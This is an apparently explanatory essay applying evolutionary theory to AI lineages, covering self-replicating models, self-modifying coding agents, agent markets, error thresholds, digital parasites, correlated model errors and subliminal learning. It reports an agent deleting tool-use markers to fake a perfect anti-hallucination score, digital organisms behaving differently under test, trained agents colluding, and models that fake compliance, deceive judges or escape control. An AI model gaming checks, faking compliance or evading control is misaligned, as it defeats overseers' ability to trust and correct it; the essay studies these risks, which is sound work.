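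Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so theory predicts that selection will favour more accurate copying. As predicted, the average number of errors per copy fell from as many as 7 to 0.04. Shvartzman and Ram were surprised to find a mutation that reduced errors by about 16% without changing the network's design. Networks also made 2.3 times as many copying errors when they were given random images instead of digits, so an unfamiliar environment could change how accurately they reproduced, as well as which of them succeeded.

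In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied small language models that each write out a text, their genome, which a computer then runs as a program to train the offspring. Hintze started a population of 100 from a model deliberately made poor at copying itself. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, but after 16 generations the figure was 92%. Two mutations explained the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of the program that helped set the network's size or training. Theory had predicted that copying would become more accurate, but hardly anyone would have guessed that these mutations would be the cause.

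The pressure for accurate copying can also end evolution. In another of Hintze's experiments, each model wrote out a program that copied its weights to its offspring and added mutations. Hintze selected models whose output was good at catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. In twelve populations, a mutation turned the line that added mutations into a comment, which computers ignore, so every later copy was exact.

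In organisms, chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep the mutation rate above zero, but these models had no such limit. Their populations resemble the "locked" copies in the mathematical theory of self-designing AIs, except that they stopped mutating long before they mastered the task.

Traits decayed when they were not under selection. Hintze gave one lineage 100 facts to carry and selected it only for copying itself accurately and efficiently. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. This weakens the comparison between escaped AI and feral dogs. A trait like politeness may fade from an AI lineage even if it carries no disadvantage, as long as copying is imperfect and nothing selects for the trait.

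### Passing the test without doing the task

The experimenters in these studies chose what to reward, but populations often evolved unintended ways to earn the reward. Joel Lehman and many colleagues collected such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one case, simulated creatures selected for moving fast earned the reward by growing tall and falling over.

In Avida, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep his organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and to stop copying themselves when they received them.

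Ofria then made the test inputs match the ordinary ones. Some organisms evolved to perform the rewarded operations only some of the time, so they often passed the test and could still reproduce faster afterwards. These programs did not understand tests or intend to deceive anyone. They are direct evidence that selection can make tested and untested behaviour differ without any prior selfish aim, which critics of Hendrycks had doubted.

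Selecting parents by a badly chosen measure can even destroy a population. In an early version of his experiment, Hintze chose parents according to how quickly they could be trained. One mutant had lost the settings that made it train properly, so its training took almost no time. It filled 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17, but its offspring couldn't copy themselves, and the population died out in generation 18. Evolutionary theory explains this easily, because Hintze had selected for training speed, while fitness depends on having descendants that can themselves reproduce.

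Modern AI agents have also improved through repeated modification and selection. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started with one coding agent built around a fixed language model. During 80 rounds of self-modification and testing, the system chose parents from a growing archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests fixing faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

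The gains carried over to a different model. When the researchers ran both agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19% on SWE-bench and the best evolved agent scored 59.5%. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues had kept weaker agents in the archive because they expected them to be useful as ancestors. A version of the method that always built on the latest working agent did worse.

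*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive each clade (an ancestor and all its descendants) is. This is closer to selecting for a lineage's success, though the designers still decide what counts as success.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from making up the results of software tools they hadn't run. The software added special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and the researchers counted a result as made up if the markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67.

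The researchers had hidden the code that checked for pretence, because they found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, had given them reason to expect cheating, but they couldn't use it to predict which part of the system an agent would tamper with.

### Agents in a market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, evolved populations of 20 agents that answered multiplication and subtraction problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. A language model wrote the new agent's instructions by rewording those of one of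 the five most profitable agents.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. Another charged one unit for each token (piece of text) an agent produced, so it could afford only 100 tokens per answer. In a third group, the researchers removed and copied agents at random. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Rule | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
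|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents didn't know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned this. In the market that charged for tokens, instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" spread. Nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy still collapsed because selection favoured short answers and this model calculates better when it writes out its working.

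Biologists have long known that selection on one trait can change another, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about this connection. Their experiment shows that people can predict such side effects when they understand how the traits are linked. The experiment also needed customers who paid for answers without checking them.

Accuracy in the randomly copied group rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. With only ten runs, this could have been chance, but the model that reworded the instructions may also have tended to make them more careful, which would be a change in transmission in the Price equation. Up to half of the 57-point gain in the first market might have the same cause. Without the comparison group, the researchers could have credited all of that gain to selection.

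Agents can also change without births or deaths. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learned from a record of earlier actions and rewards. In one test, agents could solve mathematical problems directly or use a tool, which lowered their reward by 0.5 units. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so using the tool increased the expected reward if it improved the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

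The agents gained experience on easy problems, where they didn't need the tool, and then faced hard ones. One model with extra training in the tool used it on 57% of the hard problems at first and 17% after five rounds, while its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. Han and colleagues call such drift self-interested, but by these figures the agent saved about 0.2 units per hard problem and lost 0.7. It was following a habit that had worked on easy problems, much as an animal may follow an old adaptation in new surroundings.

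Han and colleagues also let groups of eight agents decide whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% if enough others joined and lost 20% otherwise, while the rest kept what they had. Game theory predicts a tipping point here, because each agent has more reason to join when it expects others to join. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion tended to spread from round to round. When six or eight were needed, early failures made agents less likely to join, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

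With a threshold of four, the more effective of two methods of training against collusion lowered the initial collusion rate from 77% to 36%. But the rate rose as the agents saw collusion succeed. In one run, five of the eight trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The theory predicted that a tipping point would exist, but the outcome depended on a threshold the researchers had set and on what happened to the first few agents that risked colluding.

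## What can be predicted when environment and architecture are unknown?

Evolutionary theory can predict which AI variant will spread if we know how many copies each variant leaves in a particular environment and how the copying works. Experimenters usually know both because they choose them. Nobody knows either for AI lineages that might one day compete outside experiments, so most predictions about them can only be conditional.

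### The same trait in different environments

Suppose that exploitative AI agents take computing power from others whenever they can, while cooperative agents use only what people give them. Where computing power is easy to seize, let exploitative agents grow by 5% per generation and cooperative ones by 2%. If the two start out equally common, their ratio after 50 generations is

$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.02}\right)^{50} \approx 4.3$$

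and exploitative agents make up 81% of the population. If people instead allot computing power to the systems they trust, the growth rates might swap. Cooperative agents would then make up 81%, although neither type of agent has changed. Knowing that an agent is exploitative therefore doesn't tell anyone how fit it is.

The size of the shift is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If cooperative agents really grew by 3% in the first environment, the ratio after 50 generations would be 2.6 instead of 4.3.

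Lo and Zhao work through a case with four inherited types. Self-directed agents devote all their resources to their own replication. Compliant agents give up 10% of their reproduction to serve people. Display agents are self-directed but give up 15% to look compliant, and escape agents give up 20% to copy themselves where people have no control. People penalise agents they judge to be self-directed, but misjudge 10% of the compliant agents and 10% of the openly self-directed ones. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, relative to an unpenalised self-directed agent.

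| Penalty on reproduction | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that, mistaken penalties hurt compliant agents so much that agents faking compliance do better. But if the handicap from faking were 20%, the same as from escaping, rather than 15%, compliance would win at every penalty above 12%. This five-point difference can determine whether harsh penalties produce honest or dishonest agents, and nobody has measured the handicap from faking in real AI systems.

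The way people judge AI systems is also part of the environment. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. If the gains from real ability and from deceiving the judges add together, evolution pushes both traits to their highest possible level. This requires an upper limit on fitness and some chance of locked copies, which never change again. If automated tests replace the judges, selection for deceiving people disappears, although systems may still find ways to cheat the tests. The result assumes that ability and deception evolve independently, which is doubtful, since a more able system would probably also be better at deceiving.

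### When lineages change their own environment

So far, each type's growth rate has stayed the same no matter how common the type became. But often a type's growth rate will depend on what other agents do. John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to study such cases in animals in 1973, and the same method works for AI agents.

Suppose a cooperative agent grows by 4% per generation when it meets cooperators and not at all when it meets exploiters. An exploiter grows by 8% among cooperators but shrinks by 4% among other exploiters, because they waste resources on fighting. If a share $x$ of the population exploits and agents meet at random, exploiters grow by $8 - 12x$ percent and cooperators by $4 - 4x$ percent. Exploiters do better than cooperators while they are rare and worse once they are common, so the population settles at half and half. Both types then grow by 2%, although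 a population of only cooperators would grow by 4%.

If exploiters learned to settle their disputes with little loss and grew by 1% when interacting with each other, they would replace all the cooperators, and the whole population would grow by only 1%. Selection can therefore leave every lineage worse off, and a small change in how exploiters treat each other can determine whether any cooperators remain.

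Lineages can also change the environment they all share. Agents that steal computing power give owners a reason to secure their machines. If owners do so after 20 generations in the first example, and the growth rates swap for the remaining 30, exploitative agents reach 64% of the population and then fall to 43%. Lo and Zhao describe a slower change of this kind. People can restore only a limited number of failed AI systems, so as the AI population grows, each system is less likely to be restored and has less to gain from pleasing people.

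Even if we correctly predict which type will win, we may have little idea when. If a type's growth advantage is 2.9% per generation, as in the first example, and its rivals outnumber it a million to one, it needs about 480 generations to catch up. That is 20 days if a generation lasts an hour, but 240 years if it lasts six months, as it might for a company's model releases. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come close to its long-run mix. For these estimates to hold, the environment would have to stay the same throughout.

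### What counts as an individual

We can count descendants only after deciding what the individuals are. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes three ways AI might become part of human evolution, and the individuals are different in each.

Current language models mostly resemble a system that persists without having offspring, while a company retrains and updates it. If that counts as one individual changing over time, selection between copies explains none of the change. Alternatively, AI systems could copy themselves and form partnerships with people, much as separate microbes once merged to form the complex cells of animals and plants. Families could also pass AI down, with each child receiving a system derived from those its parents used. A person and an AI would then reproduce as a unit.

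These arrangements lead to opposite predictions. A self-copying agent can multiply while the human population shrinks, but an AI that passes from parent to child needs a human birth for each new copy. Selection would therefore favour inherited AI whose users raise more children. People might not like the result, since an AI that pressured its users into having large families could also spread this way.

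The boundaries of an individual can also shift. Dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish carry cancers whose cells pass from one animal to another. Rainey points out that these cells began as parts of an animal's body and now evolve as separate populations. Similarly, a file describing a skill may begin as one agent's tool and spread among unrelated agents until its success no longer depends on the agent that wrote it. Evolutionary theory can describe either the file or the agent as the individual, but until we know how agents share files, it can't predict which one selection will mainly act on.

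### The error threshold

The accuracy of copying limits what selection can preserve. Manfred Eigen discovered this limit in 1971 while studying molecules that copy themselves with errors. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains it by comparing two types. Each type's replacement rate is its number of offspring multiplied by the share of those offspring that carry no mutation. The fitter type survives only if its replacement rate is higher than that of the type its mutants turn into.

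Suppose a favoured version of an agent leaves $\sigma$ times as many copies as altered versions do, and that each copy suffers $U$ harmful changes on average. If the changes occur independently, the chance that a copy has none is $e^{-U}$. The favoured version then survives only if

$$\sigma e^{-U} > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad U < \ln \sigma$$

Harmful changes must stay below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per copy, when the advantage is twofold, and below about 0.095 when it is 10%. The same rule applies to the habit in the opening section, which raised an agent's number of copies by 20% and disappeared once more than one copy in six lost it.

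The favoured version becomes a minority well before the limit. With a twofold advantage, it makes up 81% of the population at 0.1 harmful changes per copy and 21% at 0.5. Biologists call its loss beyond the limit an error catastrophe. Bull and colleagues stress that this differs from extinction because the altered versions carry on. The population dies out only if no version can replace itself.

The formula assumes that any harmful change removes the whole advantage and that nothing repairs the damage. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, warns that many researchers treated results for this simple case as general. Suppose instead that an agent has ten separate instructions, each of which raises its number of copies by 20%, and that copying spoils each instruction 5% of the time, for an average of 0.5 harmful changes per copy. A complete set has only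 a 20% advantage over a set missing one instruction, so the formula would put the limit at only 0.18 harmful changes per copy. But most rivals lack several instructions, and in a large population selection keeps each instruction in 70% of agents and the complete set in about 3%.

Researchers also disagree about lethal mutations. Wilke cites a mathematical proof that an error threshold exists only if no mutation is lethal, while *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* concludes that one can exist even when some are. The second view seems right for the simple case above, because if lethal changes are equally common in both versions, they reduce both replacement rates by the same factor and don't affect the comparison. So an edit that stops an agent from running does little to degrade its lineage, because the agent can't pass it on, and edits that leave the agent running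 slightly worse do more lasting damage.

When copying is inaccurate, robust versions can beat fitter ones. In one of Bull and colleagues' examples, the fitter type leaves three offspring and the other leaves two, but the fitter type's offspring are twice as likely to carry mutations. If 25% of the less fit type's offspring mutate, 50% of the fitter type's do, and both types average 1.5 unmutated offspring. At any higher error rate, the less fit type wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Wilke reports that it occurred in populations of only 250 digital organisms. Among AI agents, plain instructions that still work when reworded might displace instructions that work better but depend on exact phrasing.

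### Can exact copying stop evolution?

Copying errors hardly limit what a lineage of weights can preserve. The 119-gigabyte model in the break-in experiments has about 950 billion bits. Even if every wrong bit did harm, a version with a twofold advantage would survive at any error rate below about seven bits in ten trillion. Ordinary software can stay below that rate by using a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the software copies the file again.

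An agent that copies its text files unchanged is just as accurate, but one that rewrites them for each copy may not be. Suppose each rewriting has a 1% chance of spoiling any given instruction, and the instructions are useful only as a complete set, like the steps for logging in to a server. A lineage with a twofold advantage could then preserve at most 69 instructions, and one with a 20% advantage only 18. Eigen described the threshold as a limit on how much information a genome can hold at a given error rate. No one seems to have measured this error rate for agents that condense their own notes.

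In molecules, useful variation and harmful errors both come from inaccurate copying. An AI agent can instead make large changes to its instructions, test the result, and copy the new version only if it works. It can therefore vary a great deal and still pass on few harmful changes, provided its tests detect the harm.

Exact copying removes one source of new variation, as in the twelve populations of language models that lost the ability to mutate. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, evolution nearly stops if fitness has an upper limit and systems steadily produce locked copies, because these copies eventually take over the whole population. If systems only have a fixed chance of producing an offspring at least as fit as themselves, without locking it, average fitness may keep fluctuating. If fitness has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking the locked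 ones, and a large share of the population may repeatedly consist of failed designs.

The theorem also assumes that each program's fitness never changes. A lineage that locks itself by copying itself exactly stops only its own evolution. If the environment changes, it may lose its lead and be unable to adapt, while rivals that still vary improve.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that unrestrained competition could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating every kind of being that people care about. For example, minds that enjoy leisure might lose to ones that only work. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which forms of life prosper. This would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A world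 government or a dominant AI could fill this role if it could prevent serious challenges to its authority.

Bostrom's argument is sound as a conditional claim. A single power (a "singleton") that controls all reproduction can remove the reproductive advantage of harmful traits, even without requiring exact copies. But it would have to gain control before any lineage spread beyond its reach, keep its own departments or copies from competing with each other, and enforce its rules almost perfectly, because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out, imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. A singleton could also preserve bad values as easily as good ones, so its ability to stop evolution wouldn't by itself make it desirable.

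### Designed variation and inherited learning

In their comparison of the three modes of inheritance, Lo and Zhao also estimate how much time AI lineages could save by learning and by designing their own variants. As with the animals that nest in a valley or on a plateau, each individual chooses between two actions, and only those whose action suits the current state of the environment leave offspring. If an action succeeds with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of the lineage chooses it, the lineage's growth rate falls short of the best possible by

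$$R = p \ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

The loss is zero when $f = p$, so the best lineage matches its behaviour to the odds. Lo and Zhao suppose that $p$ rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already chooses the action 60% of the time, while the rest still choose it 40% of the time and lose about 8% of growth per generation. The table shows the average number of generations the population needs to reduce its loss to a hundredth of the original.

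| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection only | 145 |
| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes 10% of the gap per generation | 22 |
| The same, plus one designed variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with the best of ten designed variants | 3.9 |

Under selection alone, most of the time is spent waiting for the rare type to spread, which takes about 114 generations by Lo and Zhao's formula. Learning removes this wait because the rest of the population can improve too. A designed variant saves more time by closing a random share of the gap, up to half. Trying ten variants instead of one saves only about two more generations, because even the best variant can't close more than half the gap.

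Learning doesn't always speed up adaptation in the long run. The 10% figure is the share of the gap an individual closes by learning, multiplied by the share of that improvement its offspring inherit. An agent that closes half the gap and passes on a fifth of its improvement just reaches 10%. Below about 8%, the last stages of adaptation are slower than under selection alone, because learning makes the two lineages more alike and the better-adapted one loses much of the advantage that would have let it take over.

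These numbers show how large the differences between architectures could be, but they aren't forecasts of how fast any real system will adapt. In the model, every variant moves towards the right behaviour, whereas a real agent may make itself worse. The model also leaves out mutation, which could supply the right behaviour under selection alone.

When variation is designed, the outcome depends heavily on what the designer aims at. Suppose the evaluator in this example treats 55% as the ideal when it is really 60%. The agents quickly settle at 55%, and testing more variants only gets them there sooner. The few individuals that behave correctly then have an advantage of just 0.5% per generation, so they would need about 1,800 generations to catch up with the rest. To predict the population's behaviour over the next hundred generations, an observer would do better to study the evaluator than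 the environment.

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* uses a similar point to argue that selection explains little about companies. One round of selection that removes half of a population supplies one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. People who redesign a company can make a change that takes thousands of bits to describe, while bankruptcy adds only a few. *Seq Rerun No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a summary of the essay, adds that a trait must stay correlated with fitness over many generations of accurate inheritance before selection can build anything complex.

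This is a good reason to expect selection to explain little about a company's successive AI models, which go through few generations and are heavily designed. It is a weaker reason for agents that consist of text files. At one bit per generation and one generation per hour, selection could supply up to a thousand bits in six weeks, but only if the environment kept rewarding the same traits.

Retraining, which Rainey likens to Lamarckian inheritance, can pass on damage as well as improvements. If a system has learned to flatter its users, its successor may start out with the habit, even if selection never favoured flattery.

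### Exchange of components

Most of the calculations so far assume that lineages branch but never join. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* makes this assumption explicitly and leaves out merged code, partly reused systems and communication between AIs. Real agents could easily violate this assumption, because one agent can copy a skill file from another and developers can merge the weights of two models.

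Exchange brings useful traits together. Suppose that in a population of a million agents, 1% have one useful skill and 1% have another, but no lineage has both. Without exchange, a lineage can have both only if it reinvents the skill it lacks. If agents exchange skills freely without changing how common each skill is, about 100 agents will have both. Exchange can also undo copying damage, because an agent with a damaged instruction can get an intact copy from another agent. Agents could therefore preserve more instructions than the error threshold suggests.

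But exchange also means that a trait can spread or disappear independently of the lineage it came from. If 100 related agents give a skill to 500 unrelated ones and the original 100 then shut down, their lineage is extinct, but five times as many agents have the skill as before. Someone who correctly predicted which lineage would survive could therefore still be wrong about which behaviour would. Predicting behaviour requires knowing how often agents adopt components from unrelated agents, what they check first, and whether a component still works in its new surroundings.

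### Grading the predictions

Predictions about AI lineages differ greatly in how much support evolutionary theory gives them.

| Prediction | Support from theory |
|---|---|
| A variant that leaves more copies than its rivals becomes more common, if all copies are exact and nothing else adds or changes members. | True by definition |
| A favoured set of instructions disappears if harmful changes per copy exceed the logarithm of its advantage. | Holds if any harmful change costs the whole advantage and nothing repairs the damage |
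| Lineages that design their own variants adapt faster than lineages that rely on selection. | Holds if learning is effective enough and the evaluator rewards the right behaviour |
| Imperfect control makes AI better at escaping control. | Holds if the ability to escape is heritable and the survivors have time to multiply |
| Evolved AI will exploit people. | Unsupported without knowledge of the environment |
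| Evolved AI will keep people because they are useful. | Unsupported without knowledge of what people supply and whether AI can get it elsewhere |

Statements that are true by definition can still help us find mistakes. For example, because of how fitness is defined, anyone who claims that selection favours deceptive agents has to show that deceptive agents leave more copies than honest ones. The definition alone isn't enough to show this.

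Conditional predictions are the most useful part of the theory, because people can check the conditions and sometimes change them. Even if the mathematics is correct, these predictions can fail when their conditions aren't met. For example, Wilke notes that the standard conclusions about mutation and selection no longer apply when a variant's fitness depends on how common the other variants are, which will often be true of agents that compete or trade with each other.

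Evolutionary theory alone cannot support specific forecasts, such as that AI will turn against people within a certain number of years. Such forecasts would also require knowing the growth rates of the competing types, how accurately they copy themselves, how they exchange components, and how people will respond. Lo and Zhao describe the thresholds in their model of humans and AI as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts, because the quantities involved are hard to estimate.

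Short-term forecasts may be possible where someone controls the environment and keeps records. A company could measure how fast two variants of an agent spread among its customers and predict their shares for the following month. It would have to measure again whenever it changed its prices, its tests or the way agents share files.

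## Which parasites and harmful memes could AI lineages share?

A parasite can pass from one AI lineage to another only if both have the weakness it exploits. Copies of one model share nearly all their weaknesses, and different language models share many. Some memes that spread through chatbots also influence people, who then help spread them.

### Parasites in Tierra and Avida

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, by the biologist Thomas Ray, explains how parasites that nobody had designed evolved in Tierra, the world of self-copying programs that Müller and colleagues cite. Tierra is a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions, which measured its own length, reserved space for an offspring and copied itself there one instruction at a time. No program could write over another, but any program could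 run another's code.

The first parasites needed only one mutation. Short patterns of instructions marked the important places in each program. In one mutant, the pattern for the start of the copying code changed into the pattern for the end of the program. The mutant calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only those to its offspring, leaving out the copying code. The offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but if a complete program lay nearby, the search for the missing pattern led to that neighbour's copying code, and the offspring reproduced by running it.

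Ray's 1991 paper *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* notes that the parasites did not harm hosts directly but competed with them. The parasites were shorter than the hosts, so they reproduced faster. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach and died out, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved immunity, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Ray tested 15 variants of that length against an immune host, and only one could live on it. Later, hyper-parasites evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced its record of what to copy, so the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

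The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. This population then evolved programs that could copy themselves only beside similar neighbours. Cheats 27 instructions long invaded by intercepting control as it passed from one neighbour to the next. A population that has eliminated its parasites can still be vulnerable to new ones because its members are so similar.

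Parasites can also preserve variety. Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different lengths and turned off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only 8 lengths remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite, 15 lengths survived. This was a single comparison, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Researchers have studied the same question in Avida, where parasites take processing time from their hosts. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that a parasite can infect a host only if it performs at least one of the logical tasks the host performs. A host that switches to tasks few parasites can do is resistant until the parasites catch up. *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile* cites earlier Avida work on how parasites maintain the diversity of their hosts. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of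 Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that coevolution with parasites also led to complex traits and made populations better at evolving further. A likely reason is that hosts escape by taking up harder tasks and parasites follow them. Parasites might similarly make AI lineages more capable.

### Why uniform populations are exposed

Biologists call this kind of race the Red Queen hypothesis. Leigh Van Valen named it in 1973 after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In its best-known form, parasites adapt to whichever host type is most common, so common types lose their advantage to rare ones.

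Suppose there are two types of agent, A and B, and each parasite can attack only one type. In each generation, all the parasites match the type that was most common in the previous generation. An agent leaves 0.8 copies if the parasites match its type and 1.6 if they don't. Type A has long been the most common and starts with 90% of the population.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
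|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of type A | 90% | 82% | 69% | 53% | 36% | 22% | 36% | 53% | 69% |

Type A's share keeps falling for two generations after it has almost lost its majority, because the parasites are slow to switch targets. Once they switch to B, A recovers. A's share then cycles between 22% and 69% every six generations. Each type is attacked in three of those six generations, so its numbers roughly double over the cycle ($1.6^3 \times 0.8^3 \approx 2.1$). A population of only type A would always be under attack and would shrink by 20% per generation until it died out.

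A variety of models can also stop a parasite from spreading at all. Suppose a harmful text works on only one model, and each affected agent would pass it to three others if all agents ran that model. The text can spread only while more than a third of agents run that model, so the most popular model is the most exposed.

Both calculations assume that what works on one type fails on the other. Using ten different models gives agents little protection if all ten share the same weakness.

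### How often different models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In a second set with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models may therefore make more similar mistakes as they improve.

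Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent.

Work from 2026 has found similar overlap in other tasks. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the average correlation between the errors of nine models used as judges and found it to be 0.391. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

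$$n = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.5.

Someone who chooses AI systems whose failures have a low average pairwise correlation could still miss the most dangerous case, a weakness that all of them share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail. But Chen also proves that two sets of models can have identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often all their models fail at once.

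Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate at which both accept one is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

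Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activations and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, two models would both accept 9.8% of them at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower. Halving each model's error rate would reduce the shared errors to 4.2%, even at the higher correlation. In the actual measurements, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the shared error rate from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

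All these studies used questions with known answers, so they are indirect evidence about parasites. Two models may both answer a question about a law incorrectly but respond differently to a harmful text. The results do show that coming from different companies or having different architectures isn't enough to make two models different types in the Red Queen's sense.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

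Some weaknesses are much more specific to close relatives. One is subliminal learning, which the opening section illustrated with a liking for owls that passed between models through lists of numbers. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and have it write number sequences. They remove anything that refers to the trait, fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers and ask the student for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors (harmful behaviours triggered by a particular input) passed between models in the same way. Inspecting the data for harmful content doesn't prevent this, because the data contain none that a reader could recognise.

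The original study found that the transfer worked when teacher and student shared a base model, the model from which developers had made both. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires the same shift, and with it the liking for owls. A student with a different base model represents owls differently, so imitating the numbers does little to pass on the liking. When Blank and colleagues shifted the model OLMo towards a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

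Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a common base model. They worked mainly with small models from the Pythia family, whose developers trained several versions from different starting weights or with the training data in a different order. Tang and colleagues counted the students that became more likely to name the target animal than any control student. The control students had learned from a teacher without the preference. The last column shows how much those students' probability of naming the animal rose, compared with a matching control.

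| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models was real but usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between models than within one.

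The common base mattered less when Tang and colleagues trained the student differently. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears then passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But those probabilities included the ones for animal names. When the researchers left these out in one test with two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing passed from the smaller model to the larger. The student had apparently learned mostly from the names, which mean the same to any model with the same vocabulary.

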